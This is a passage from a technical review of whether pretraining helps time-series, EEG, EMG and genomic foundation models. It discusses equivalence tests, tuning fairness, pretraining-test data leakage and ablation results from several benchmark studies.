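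To support a claim of "no real difference", one needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher picks a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For back pain studies, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients report feeling slightly better. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. The researcher runs a one-sided test against each possibility and, if both are rejected, can treat the two methods as equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ leads to the same decision.

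Suppose 2 points is the smallest gain worth having. MOMENT-Base has the smallest gain in the study, but its 95% interval reaches 4.67, and a 90% interval would still reach about 4.2. The result is therefore neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero, which Lakens calls undetermined. A rough calculation with his sample-size formula shows how far the archive is from settling the matter. The standard deviation of Mantis's gains across datasets is about 7.6 points. Even if the true gain were exactly zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points would require

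n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × (7.6 / 2)² ≈ 124 datasets,

and the archive has 30.

Too few training runs can also make it hard to show that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, revisited a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were equivalent within a margin of 0.01. An 80% chance would require twelve runs each, even if the methods were exactly equal.

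### Variation across seeds and across datasets

In the time series study, the average score of an untrained encoder had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.5 points across random seeds, while Mantis's gains had a spread of 7.6 points across datasets. Adding datasets would therefore narrow the intervals in the table, but running fifty seeds instead of five would barely change them.

Knopov and Shvai separate two sources of noise in a method's average score on one benchmark:

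variance of the average = (σ² + v) / n

Here n is the number of independent runs, σ² is the variance from run to run, and v is the extra noise from a limited number of test examples, assuming each run gets a fresh test sample. More runs reduce both terms, while a larger test set reduces only v. Checking whether the result would hold on a different benchmark requires several benchmarks, not just more runs or test examples.

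Papers often report a ± figure from five seeds on a single dataset. This figure measures how repeatable the result is on that dataset, and it greatly understates the uncertainty about results on a new one. Even within one dataset, the seed may not be the main source of random variation. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found that results varied more with the choice of training and test examples than with the model's seed. For EEG, this makes the number of people in the test set at least as important as the number of runs.

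The time series study also doesn't measure how much its results depend on the pretraining seed. It has five randomly initialized copies of each network but only one pretrained copy, the released one. Pretraining MOMENT again with a different seed might produce somewhat better or worse weights, and nobody outside the development team can easily find out how much they would differ. Language researchers can measure this variation for BERT, because the MultiBERTs collection contains 25 separately pretrained copies.

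### Equal tuning and enough training

Statistical tests can't correct for a comparison in which one method was set up more carefully than the other. In *Mantis*, Feofanov, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the same frozen encoder with seven classifier setups on the UCR archive, a collection of single-channel datasets. Logistic regression scored 83.7% when they first rescaled every feature to the same spread, and 76.3% when they didn't. A linear layer trained by gradient descent without rescaling scored 66.9%. With identical pretraining, the best and worst setups differ by 17 points, more than six times the average pretraining gain in the time series study.

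Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim guard against this by choosing each classifier's settings in the same way for pretrained and random encoders. They split the training examples into three parts, train on two, score on the third and rotate, and they use the test examples only once, at the end. The comparison may still favour pretraining, because the developers of these models chose architectures that worked well with pretraining, and nobody tuned the random starting weights to be useful on their own. The untrained networks might do better with a different random initialisation.

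A fair comparison gives competing methods the same care as the proposed one. Feofanov and colleagues picked the best layer for nearly all the foundation models they compared, not just their own. They also strengthened Catch22, a classical set of summary statistics, by computing the statistics separately for patches of each series. This version averaged 79.7% on UCR, ahead of MOMENT and NuTime but behind Mantis at 82.0%.

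When researchers also train the encoders, they need to tune each network's settings separately and train it for enough passes through the data to converge. EEGNet, for example, improved with tuning, and in object detection, randomly initialised networks have caught up with pretrained ones when trained for longer.

Developers of very large models can reasonably say they lack the compute to do this for pretraining, or for from-scratch controls with hundreds of millions of weights. Pretraining Brain-OF once took about 32,000 processor-hours, so trying just 20 pretraining settings would take about 645,000. That doesn't excuse a poorly tuned small baseline, since a thorough search for a network with a few thousand weights takes very little compute compared with one pretraining run.

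When tuning is unequal, it also matters which model won. If a large model beats a small one despite having fewer tuning trials, the result holds, because more tuning could only have raised the large model's score. If it loses, its developers can fairly object that the comparison was incomplete. Undertuning a from-scratch control has the opposite effect, making the gain from pretraining look too large.

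A workable compromise is to fix a tuning budget in advance and publish it, but no unit for the budget is neutral. An equal number of trials takes far more computing time for the large network, while equal computing time may allow the small network hundreds of times as many trials. Tuning a smaller version of the large architecture and reusing its settings takes less computing time, but the best settings may change with size.

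### Overlap between pretraining data and test data

The study's one significant result has a limitation that none of these tests can detect. *NuTime* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2023) assembled about 1.89 million sequences for pretraining, and 1,386,874 of them (73%) came from the UEA archive, which also supplied the test data. It used only the official training portions, so the model never saw a test example. But the model had already seen plenty of data from the same sensors and tasks, so its gain of 5.19 points is poor evidence of what pretraining would add on a new kind of data.

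Pretraining on data from the evaluation archive doesn't guarantee a large gain. Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) also used the training portions of UCR and UEA as one of four pretraining sources in *MOMENT*, and the three MOMENT models gained only 1.4 to 2.3 points. Feofanov and colleagues avoided this overlap by pretraining the current version of Mantis entirely on synthetic series. An earlier version used a corpus similar to NuTime's.

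Any test data that leak into pretraining add directly to the measured gain, even with a matched control, because only the pretrained network can benefit from having seen them. Avoiding leaks is hard because researchers draw on the same public archives for pretraining and testing. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used for pretraining or fine-tuning. The same data also circulate under different names. For example, one electricity dataset appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL".

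Information can leak even when no test series appears in the pretraining data. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small Transformer to forecast the S&P 500, which they kept out of the training data. One version was trained on seven other stock indices up to December 2019, and the other on the same indices through 2020, including the COVID-19 crash. Up to the start of May 2020, the second version's average error was about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the first, because the other indices had fallen at the same time as the S&P 500.

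It is less certain how much leakage inflates the scores of released models. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos, a forecasting model, on rain gauge records. They checked day by day that 299 stretches of daily rainfall were in its released training files, then compared its performance on those with its performance on stretches from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall it had trained on. They did not conclude that leakage had no effect, because their uncertainty interval still allowed an advantage of up to about 6% of the model's prediction loss.

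Their second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues planted exact copies of series in the training data of several models and found that the models needed 8 to 80 exposures before they forecast a copy measurably better, except for one family, which showed no effect. They estimate that Chronos had seen each day of the rainfall records about once. The bound covers only one model family and one kind of data, and it doesn't account for leakage through related series, such as the neighbouring gauges that had recorded much of the same weather.

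Meyer and colleagues want benchmarks to use only data recorded after every competing model finished training. This is sound for ranking models but doesn't work for measuring leakage, because newer data differ from older data in other ways. In the rainfall study, recordings from 2024 onward were easier to forecast, and the difference was about twice the size of the effect Yang and colleagues were trying to detect. For EEG, the simplest safeguard is to extend the cross-subject rule to pretraining, so that nobody in the test set contributes a recording to any stage of training, including the unlabelled stage.

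## What did an ablation study of four EEG models find?

EEG-FM-Audit, by Wang and colleagues, compares four pretrained EEG models with five supervised ones, then removes the pretrained models' learning stages one at a time. The first version, from May 2026, used three datasets and systematically searched for good settings only for the supervised models. The November revision added a fourth dataset and extended the search to how the pretrained models are fine-tuned. Some scores changed between the two versions.

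### Nine networks and four datasets

The four pretrained models are LaBraM, NeuroGPT, NeuroLM and EEGPT. NeuroGPT attaches an EEG encoder to OpenAI's text model GPT-2 and learns to predict hidden chunks of a recording from the chunks before them. NeuroLM also builds on a text model. It turns EEG into codes compatible with the text model's vocabulary, learns to predict the next piece of signal, and then learns to answer written questions about a recording. EEGPT learns to restore hidden patches and, at the same time, to match the features that a second branch computes from the unmasked signal. NeuroGPT's pretraining used about 5,656 hours of EEG, and NeuroLM's used about 25,000 hours.

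Of the five supervised models, only EEGNet is general-purpose. Researchers designed CSPNet, TS-SEFFNet, MSCFormer and CTNet for motor imagery (imagined movement). As a group, the supervised models are therefore strong on motor imagery and probably weaker on hospital recordings, where a network built for clinical EEG might have scored higher.

Two of the datasets come from Temple University Hospital. TUAB has 409,445 ten-second segments, labelled normal or abnormal. TUEV has 112,491 five-second segments in six classes. Three of the classes are patterns linked to epilepsy, and the others are artefacts, eye movements and background activity. The two small datasets are SEED-IV, a test of emotion recognition, and BCI IV 2b, in which nine people imagined moving their left or right hand. Each person did five sessions of 160 trials, which makes 7,200 trials in total, of which 6,400 are available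 for training when one person is held out.

LaBraM has 5.8 million parameters, or about 14 per segment in TUAB and about 900 per training trial in BCI IV 2b. The largest EEGNet in the study has about 1.5 parameters per training trial in BCI IV 2b.

On the hospital data, the study used one fixed split into training, validation and test sets and averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds. On BCI IV 2b, it used the cross-subject rotation described earlier.

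### The search for better settings

Wang and colleagues tuned the supervised models with ASHA, a search method that starts training with many different settings, stops the worst ones early and trains the rest for longer. The search covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, batch size, number of passes through the data and dropout (randomly switching off units to limit overfitting). It also covered parts of each network's design, such as the number of filters or Transformer layers. On BCI IV 2b, they ran a separate search for each test person.

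The selected settings varied widely between test people. CSPNet's best learning rate was 0.00012 for one person and 0.0068 for another, a 58-fold difference. For MSCFormer, the best number of Transformer layers was one for two people and ten for five others. The training data for any two of these runs overlap heavily, so differences this large suggest that many settings work about equally well, or that the validation scores were too noisy to tell them apart.

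In the May version, tuning raised balanced accuracy in nine of the 15 model-dataset combinations and lowered it in six. The largest gain was 0.074, for CSPNet on TUAB, and the largest drop was 0.086, for MSCFormer on TUEV. Tuning can do worse than the default settings when it picks a configuration that happens to suit the validation data.

To guard against such losses, the May procedure tested both the tuned and the default network on the test set and kept the better score. This is questionable because the test data helped to choose the model. It favours the supervised side, mostly on TUEV, where CSPNet's κ rose from 0.338 to 0.408. But the most important supervised results, EEGNet on BCI IV 2b and TS-SEFFNet on TUEV, are the same with and without this step.

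### Scores after tuning

In the revision, tuning raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy on BCI IV 2b from chance level (0.498) to 0.680, higher than any pretrained model's score. In the May version, tuning added only 0.028 on the same dataset, which implies a default score of about 0.65. The tuned score is 0.680 in both versions, so the comparison with the pretrained models is more reliable than the estimate of how much tuning helps.

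The pretrained side had its clearest win on TUEV. In the revision, EEGPT reached 0.562, against 0.486 for the best tuned supervised model. The May version gives κ for all nine networks on three datasets:

| Model | TUEV | TUAB | BCI IV 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.359 |
| CSPNet | 0.408 | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| TS-SEFFNet | 0.467 | 0.605 | 0.261 |
| MSCFormer | 0.388 | 0.594 | 0.278 |
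| CTNet | 0.193 | 0.585 | 0.279 |
| NeuroGPT (pretrained) | 0.360 | 0.558 | 0.290 |
| LaBraM (pretrained) | 0.402 | 0.610 | 0.315 |
| NeuroLM (pretrained) | 0.392 | 0.584 | 0.169 |
| EEGPT (pretrained) | 0.501 | 0.589 | 0.096 |

EEGPT scores highest of the nine networks on TUEV and lowest on BCI IV 2b. It is the only pretrained model that beats TS-SEFFNet on TUEV, where the other three score at least 0.065 below TS-SEFFNet. On TUAB, all nine networks score between 0.558 and 0.610, and LaBraM's lead of 0.005 over TS-SEFFNet is smaller than the variation between runs of either model.

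EEGNet's lead on BCI IV 2b is also uncertain. Its κ is 0.044 higher than LaBraM's, but each model's κ varies between test people with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With only nine people, the lead could easily shrink or disappear in a new group. Still, the result shows that a network with a few thousand weights can match or beat models with millions of weights and thousands of hours of pretraining.

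The May version also reports F1, which combines a class's recall with its precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct). On TUEV, LaBraM has an F1 of 0.693 and a κ of 0.402, while EEGPT has a lower F1 of 0.510 and a higher κ of 0.501. The two metrics most likely disagree because the models' code averages F1 over the six classes in different ways, with some versions giving common classes more weight. F1 can still be used to compare versions of one model in an ablation, but it's a poor way to compare different models on TUEV.

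The tuning is still uneven in the revision. The search could change the size and shape of the supervised models, but it covered only fine-tuning for the foundation models, because repeating the pretraining would take too much computing. Wang and colleagues also point out that a lower pretraining loss wouldn't guarantee a better score on the task. Their comparison is therefore a fair test of the models available to download today, but a weaker test of what pretraining could achieve, since nobody knows how close the released weights are to the best possible ones.

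### Removing one stage at a time

The three ablations remove outside data, all pretraining, or the borrowed language model. The May version reports these changes:

| What the ablation removes | Small dataset (BCI IV 2b) | Large datasets (TUAB, TUEV) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data, leaving target-only pretraining | All four models lose at least 0.048 on every measure | LaBraM and NeuroLM lose at least 0.029 on every measure; NeuroGPT and EEGPT mostly hold steady or improve |
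| All pretraining | All four models lose at least 0.045 on every measure | Most scores fall; NeuroLM improves on TUEV by 0.012 in F1 and 0.020 in κ |
| The language model | NeuroGPT loses 0.027 in balanced accuracy and 0.049 in κ | NeuroGPT improves by 0.002 to 0.009 |

NeuroLM has no entry for the language model because, as described earlier, it stopped writing answers without one.

On the small dataset, BCI IV 2b, every model needed recordings from other datasets. EEGPT's κ was 0.096 with the released weights and fell by 0.095, to chance, after pretraining on BCI IV 2b alone. Self-supervised training on a few thousand trials therefore did not help EEGPT, and its slight ability on this task came from the outside recordings.

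On the hospital datasets, LaBraM and NeuroLM, which first convert EEG into a fixed vocabulary of codes, did worse without outside data, while NeuroGPT and EEGPT, which work with continuous features, did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that a vocabulary of codes needs varied recordings to become expressive enough. This is plausible, but there are only two models of each kind, and the models also differ in size, objective and pretraining data.

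NeuroGPT's result has a simpler explanation. The model was pretrained on recordings from Temple University Hospital, which also supplied TUAB and TUEV. Replacing that corpus with TUAB alone removes many recordings but keeps the same kind of patients and equipment, so a small change in score is unsurprising. For EEGPT, some of the electrodes used in pretraining don't match those in the hospital recordings, so retraining on the hospital's data may help by giving the model the right layout. Neither explanation involves codes. Testing them against the vocabulary explanation would require pretraining a single architecture with and without codes on the same recordings.

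Removing all pretraining hurt every model on the small dataset. The ablated NeuroLM also picks a class instead of writing its answer, which is easier and may be why it did slightly better on TUEV without pretraining. A gain or loss that small therefore doesn't show whether pretraining harmed or helped the encoder.

Comparing EEGPT with and without pretraining raises a related problem. EEGPT's developers freeze the pretrained encoder and train only linear layers on top. A version without pretraining has to train its encoder on the labels, because otherwise the linear layers would receive only random features. The comparison then mixes the effect of the starting weights with the effect of training the encoder.

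The language model GPT-2 gave NeuroGPT a small advantage on imagined movement and a slight disadvantage on the TUAB hospital data. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-2 helps when a task is unlike the pretraining data. The evidence is thin, because the advantage of 0.049 in κ comes from nine people whose scores vary by about 0.13, and the disadvantages on TUAB are about the size of the differences between seeds. Removing GPT-2 also makes the network smaller, so the advantage could come from the larger network having more room to store what it learned during EEG pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest trying Transformers pretrained on images or sound, which would show whether knowledge of text contributes to the advantage.

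### Which signals the models use

The last part of the study tests whether the fine-tuned models rely on features that make sense to a neurologist. It measures how much the scores drop when the test recordings have their phase scrambled (as described earlier), noise added to the electrodes over one part of the scalp, or one frequency band deleted.

Scrambling the phases made all four models worse on every dataset. On TUEV, the models depended most on the frontal and temporal electrodes and on slow waves, which fits what clinicians know about epilepsy. On motor imagery, several models relied on the alpha and beta rhythms, which weaken over the motor areas when people imagine moving. Noise over one region lowered EEGPT's score by as much as 0.3, but NeuroLM's by less than 0.02.

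These results make it less likely that the high scores come from an irrelevant quirk of the recordings. They don't show that the sensible features came from pretraining, because the models had already been fine-tuned on labels and the probes had no untrained or purely supervised network for comparison. EEGNet might show the same dependence on slow waves in TUEV. A network trained on natural EEG would also normally struggle with scrambled signals, even if they still contained the information it needs. The experiment by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues is better evidence of what pretraining contributes, because it scrambled the pretraining recordings instead of the test recordings.

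### A large gain can still end in a loss

On small data, pretraining was essential for all four foundation models, yet a tuned EEGNet with no pretraining did better. These findings are compatible, as in the earlier comparison of CBraMod with ATCNet, because the ablation compares each large pretrained network with the same network without pretraining, while the leaderboard compares it with a small network that works well without it.

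In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) trained six foundation models and EEGNet on ten datasets, always testing on people who weren't in the training set. On five of the datasets, they also trained the foundation models' architectures from random weights. On a left-or-right motor-imagery task with 54 people, LaBraM's balanced accuracy was 0.498, which is chance, when trained from random weights. With pretrained weights it was 0.775, slightly below EEGNet's 0.786.

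Averaged over the five datasets (executed movement, motor imagery, ERPs, eyes open or closed, and seizures), the pattern is less uniform:

| Model | From scratch | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | Pretraining gain | Lead over EEGNet (0.735) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 0.609 | 0.796 | 0.187 | 0.061 |
| REVE | 0.680 | 0.788 | 0.108 | 0.053 |
| CBraMod | 0.730 | 0.742 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| LaBraM | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.146 | −0.009 |
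| BrainOmni | 0.475 | 0.715 | 0.240 | −0.020 |
| BIOT | 0.548 | 0.540 | −0.008 | −0.195 |

BrainOmni gained the most from pretraining but still finished below EEGNet. CBraMod's architecture already learned well from the labels, so it gained almost nothing from pretraining and finished about level with EEGNet. Its small average gain came almost entirely from the executed-movement task, and the pretrained version did slightly worse than the version without pretraining on the ERP, eyes and seizure tasks.

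The usual explanation is that a network with millions of weights is too large for a small dataset, and pretraining helps by giving it a sensible starting point. EEGNet doesn't need this help because its design already contains useful assumptions. It filters along time and across electrodes, much as one would to detect a rhythm weakening over one side of the motor cortex.

Architecture and training recipe must matter as well as size, because networks that seem far too big for the data can still learn. Trained from scratch on the same motor-imagery task, LaBraM, with 5.8 million parameters, stayed at chance, while REVE, the largest of the six networks at 69 million, reached 0.761. CBraMod, whose classifier alone has 41 million parameters, reached 0.751.

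When trained from scratch, BrainOmni seems never to have started learning, which points to a problem with the training recipe. Its average scores were exactly 0.250 on a four-class task and exactly 0.500 on three two-class tasks, which are the scores a network gets by giving the same answer every time. A network that had overfitted by memorising the training examples would normally give varied answers and score a little above or below chance.

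Širca and colleagues trained the randomly initialised versions on the same schedule as the pretrained ones, with at most 20 passes through the data and the learning rates recommended by the models' developers. As in the BERT experiments, these settings favour the pretrained weights. Tuning the random versions separately would probably shrink some of the large gains in the table. The drops to chance in the EEG-FM-Audit ablations raise the same doubt, since a model can score at chance either because the dataset is too small or because training failed.

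None of this weakens the leaderboard half of the argument, because a better control would reduce the gain credited to pretraining but wouldn't change the pretrained model's score or EEGNet's.

### How the other EEG benchmarks compare

*Beyond Accuracy* also didn't tune its supervised baseline, EEGNet. The top two models, NeuroRVQ and REVE, led EEGNet by 0.061 and 0.053. In the May version of EEG-FM-Audit, tuning raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy by 0.028, 0.040 and 0.062 on the audit's three datasets. Improvements of that size would remove much of the lead, although NeuroRVQ and REVE might also improve with task-specific tuning.

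Averaged over all ten datasets, EEGNet scored 0.647, NeuroRVQ 0.707, REVE 0.688 and CBraMod 0.672. Širca and colleagues found that the last three models' leads over EEGNet were statistically significant, while those of BrainOmni (0.664) and LaBraM (0.651) weren't. The test pools 100 pairs, from ten groups of test people in each of the ten datasets, so it better supports claims about new people in these datasets than about new datasets.

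There are also two reasons for caution about NeuroRVQ's first place. First, its pretraining data included movement and motor-imagery recordings from PhysioNet, a public archive. Those recordings supply two of the ten test tasks, and the eyes-open-or-closed task comes from the same collection. Second, Konstantinos Barmpas and Stefanos Zafeiriou, who co-wrote the benchmark, helped build NeuroRVQ. REVE is close behind and has neither problem.

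The foundation models' advantage was concentrated in certain tasks. On sleep staging with recordings from 151 people, all six beat EEGNet, by 0.090 to 0.130. On the motor-imagery task with 54 people, only two beat it, by at most 0.043. EEGNet may be a weak baseline for sleep staging, because it was designed for short trials and each sleep segment lasts 30 seconds. The benchmark has no supervised network built for sleep staging, which would be a harder test.

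With frozen encoders, no foundation model beat EEGNet on average. REVE came closest, at 0.633. Some of the weakness came from how the benchmark passed the encoder's output to the classifier. Several models first averaged the features of all the patches, which discards where and when each feature occurred. When Širca and colleagues kept every patch's features instead, the frozen scores of all five models they tested rose, and on four tasks NeuroRVQ reached 0.725 and REVE 0.711, against 0.741 for EEGNet. To check whether the larger classifier caused the improvement, they also repeated the averaged features until the classifier had the same number of weights, but this didn't help as much. Their benchmark has no frozen encoder with random weights as a control, so it can't show how much of the recovered information came from pretraining.

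Pretraining didn't consistently make models more robust to noise either. When Širca and colleagues added strong noise to the test recordings, EEGNet lost 0.119 in balanced accuracy. BrainOmni lost 0.063, but LaBraM, CBraMod, NeuroRVQ and REVE lost between 0.124 and 0.201. All the training and testing runs together took about 5 GPU-hours for EEGNet, 23 for LaBraM, 106 for NeuroRVQ and 610 for BrainOmni.

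An earlier study, *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (Lee, Barmpas and colleagues, 2025), found an even smaller advantage. Its fine-tuned foundation models improved on ordinary deep networks by only about 0.5%, despite having millions of parameters rather than thousands. Using LoRA reduced the number of weights that fine-tuning has to change without losing accuracy, so adapting the large models takes less computation, but running them doesn't. *Beyond Accuracy* shares two authors and much of its protocol with the earlier study, so their findings aren't independent. Its larger leads come mainly from two newer models, NeuroRVQ and REVE.

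In *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?*, an independent group (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reached a more conditional answer. They compared foundation models with compact neural networks and non-neural classical decoders under six evaluation protocols. They also built their own baseline, a plain Transformer pretrained by masked reconstruction on over 8 million EEG segments. Fine-tuned foundation models did well when one decoder served a whole population and training data were plentiful. When data were scarce, they often showed no statistically significant advantage over the compact networks or even the classical decoders. Larger neural networks weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

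This is consistent with EEG-FM-Audit, in which EEGPT performs best on TUEV, which has 112,491 segments, while EEGNet performs best on a dataset of nine people. But small datasets usually have few test people, so it's still unclear whether foundation models have a modest advantage on them.

It also conflicts with the common argument that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. The ablations suggest that pretraining may well help the large network most in that case, but that is also when a small network's size is least of a disadvantage. As the dataset grows, the pretrained network's advantage over its own control can therefore shrink while its advantage over the best alternative grows.

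*EEG-Bench* covers 11 clinical diagnosis tasks from 14 public datasets, including epilepsy, schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and mild brain injury. Foundation models did well in some settings, but simpler models often matched them, particularly when the test recordings differed systematically from the training recordings. Varied pretraining data should help most in those cases, so a tie there is stronger evidence against foundation models than a tie on a familiar dataset would be.

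## Do muscle signals, genomes and medical images show the same pattern?

In EEG, most networks did better with pretrained weights than with random ones, but small supervised models often performed about as well as the pretrained networks. Researchers have run similar ablations on muscle signals, DNA and medical images. Their controls differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, but the experiments are enough alike to show whether the EEG pattern is specific to EEG.

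### Muscle signals

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. A common task is recognising hand gestures from forearm recordings, for instance to control a prosthetic hand. In *EMG-FM-BENCH*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gathered 20 public datasets with 6 to 128 channels and tested nine pretrained models from seven families. Eight were pretrained on general time series, and the ninth, BRANT, on about a terabyte of recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

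Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network of each model from its released weights on each of 19 classification datasets. They then trained the same architecture from random weights with the same input processing, classifier, data split and learning rate. The pretrained network was more accurate in 106 of the 171 comparisons, the randomly initialised one in 63, and two were ties. Pretraining raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the 19 datasets, with gains calculated before rounding.

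| Model | Pretraining task | From random weights (%) | Pretrained, then fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) | Datasets won (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2-S | forecasting | 38.2 | 54.3 | 16.1 | 17 |
| Chronos-2-B | forecasting | 40.4 | 56.5 | 16.0 | 18 |
| TimesFM | forecasting | 31.6 | 37.9 | 6.3 | 15 |
| MOMENT-S | reconstruction | 57.4 | 60.1 | 2.7 | 13 |
| UniTS | several tasks | 37.9 | 40.2 | 2.3 | 15 |
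| BRANT | reconstruction | 20.8 | 22.8 | 2.0 | 12 |
| PatchTST | forecasting | 30.7 | 30.1 | −0.6 | 7 |
| Lag-Llama | forecasting | 42.6 | 38.0 | −4.6 | 6 |
| MOMENT-B | reconstruction | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 | 3 |

The overall average gain comes almost entirely from Chronos-2, which appears in two sizes. Without those two rows, pretraining wins 71 of 133 comparisons and the average gain is −0.3 points.

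It is unclear what sets Chronos-2 apart. Size alone doesn't explain it, because its small and large versions gained the same amount, while the larger MOMENT lost far more than the smaller one gained. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also saw no steady rise in gain across three sizes of MOMENT on general time series. Similarity between the pretraining and target data doesn't explain it either, because BRANT, the only model pretrained entirely on electrical recordings from the body, has the lowest fine-tuned score in the table. The ability to combine information across electrodes isn't the explanation, since BRANT and UniTS also have it.

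Pretraining by forecasting looks more promising, since the three largest gains came from forecasting models. But PatchTST and Lag-Llama were also pretrained by forecasting, and both lost to supervised training. They have about 1 million and 2.4 million parameters, while the three forecasting models that gained have between 28 million and 200 million. Perhaps forecasting helps only when the network is large enough to store what it learns. That guess rests on five models that also differ in architecture and pretraining data.

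Some of the losses look like failures of fine-tuning. MOMENT-B averaged 52.2% with its encoder frozen, 5.4 points better than after full fine-tuning, so fine-tuning damaged a useful encoder. On a rock-paper-scissors task, its accuracy was 69.2% when frozen and 38.5% after fine-tuning, not far above chance. Gentler fine-tuning would probably have helped, but even the frozen average is 5.1 points below that of the same architecture trained from random weights.

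Lag-Llama's gains from pretraining are even more erratic. On one dataset with 11 gestures, pretraining raised its accuracy from 28.2% to 83.9%, the best score of any model. On another with 49 gestures, the fine-tuned model scored 2.4%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer, while the version trained from scratch reached 25.1%. The average gain of −4.6 points is far from both results.

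Wu and colleagues deliberately used one learning rate, 0.00006, for every model and both arms. This keeps the comparison simple, but a shared rate can favour one arm, as in the BERT experiments. Here it could have favoured either arm in any given pair, because the rate may have been too high for MOMENT-B's pretrained weights and too low for some of the randomly initialised weights.

The training and test sets contain different trials from the same people, so the comparison also tests whether a model recognises familiar people. There is no matched from-scratch result for the foundation models on new people. This matters most for a dataset where the task is to tell from leg-muscle recordings whether someone has had a knee injury. Injury history is the same in all of a person's trials, so a model can succeed by recognising the person. Pretraining raised Chronos-2-B from 60.0% to 95.9% on this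 task, but the pretrained model scored 41.7% on people who weren't in the training set, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu and colleagues included one conventional supervised model, a recurrent network with about 2.4 million parameters. Trained from scratch, it averaged 34.5% accuracy over the 19 datasets, below seven of the nine pretrained models. This result seems to favor foundation models much more than the EEG results do, but the network was not designed for EMG or tuned, and EEGNet also did worse before tuning. MOMENT-S trained from random weights was the stronger supervised baseline, with 57.4% accuracy, and it beat every pretrained model except its own pretrained version.

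MOMENT may do well without pretraining because Wu and colleagues concatenated its features from the different electrodes. Most of the models instead average their features over all electrodes before classifying, which discards the information about which electrode produced which feature. Gestures differ largely in which muscles contract, so keeping that information should help a lot.

### Genomes

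A genome is a long string made up of the letters A, C, G and T. Genomic language models are trained like text models. Some of the letters, or all those after a certain point, are hidden, and the model learns to predict them. Typical downstream tasks are to predict whether a stretch of DNA switches a gene on or binds a particular protein.

*Genomic Foundationless Models* (2026) compares seven pretrained genome models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks. The copies did surprisingly well, and pretraining added only modest improvements. The gain depended on the architecture and on the tokenizer, which splits the sequence into units. Some models use single letters as units, some use fixed-length blocks called k-mers (six letters, for example), and others use common strings found by byte-pair encoding.

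The figures for individual models come from Paper Notes' *Tokenization to Transfer*, a second-hand summary of the study. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction, much like Cohen's kappa. On one group of tasks about histone marks, chemical tags on the proteins that package DNA, all seven models gained:

| Units the model reads | Gain in MCC from pretraining |
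|---|---|
| Single letters | Caduceus 0.014, HyenaDNA 0.031, Mistral 0.148 |
| Byte pairs | DNABERT-2 0.059, GENA-LM 0.121 |
| k-mers | NT-500M 0.111, NTv2-50M 0.177 |

Caduceus gained so little partly because its randomly initialized copy already performed well. With only 8 million parameters, that copy averaged about 0.62 on difficult tasks and beat the pretrained versions of much larger models. The study concludes that models reading single letters gain little from pretraining, while models with large vocabularies need it. Mistral is an exception, since it reads single letters but gained more from pretraining than three of the four models with larger vocabularies did.

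The tuning was more thorough here than in the EMG benchmark, with a search over learning rates and other settings for every pair of model and task. Full fine-tuning consistently beat LoRA in this search. Because LoRA keeps the starting weights fixed, using it for both the pretrained and randomly initialized networks would limit how much the random network could learn and overstate the benefit of pretraining.

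Pretraining did worse when the encoders were frozen. Five of the seven random encoders beat their pretrained counterparts at sorting sequences into nine biological types once their outputs were wide enough. As with ROCKET, a large number of random features made up for the lack of training.

In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) used a different control, training the same type of convolutional network on either a language model's frozen features or the raw DNA letters. If the pretrained features contain useful knowledge, the network trained on them should do better. In one test, the networks predicted how strongly a stretch of 230 letters drives gene activity in two human cell lines. Networks trained on features from Nucleotide Transformer, DNABERT2 and HyenaDNA all did worse than the one trained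 on raw letters. Only features from a model that Tang and colleagues had pretrained themselves did better. A more elaborate supervised network trained on the raw letters scored best.

The language models caught up with that network when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned them. But the test didn't include a copy fine-tuned from random weights, so it doesn't show what pretraining contributed.

A second test was to predict whether particular proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. Tang and colleagues gave a small network only the frequencies of two-letter combinations, and it did about as well as one given Nucleotide Transformer's summary of the whole sequence. The exception was CTCF, a protein that helps to organise chromosomes. For the other proteins, the summary apparently contained little more than simple letter statistics.

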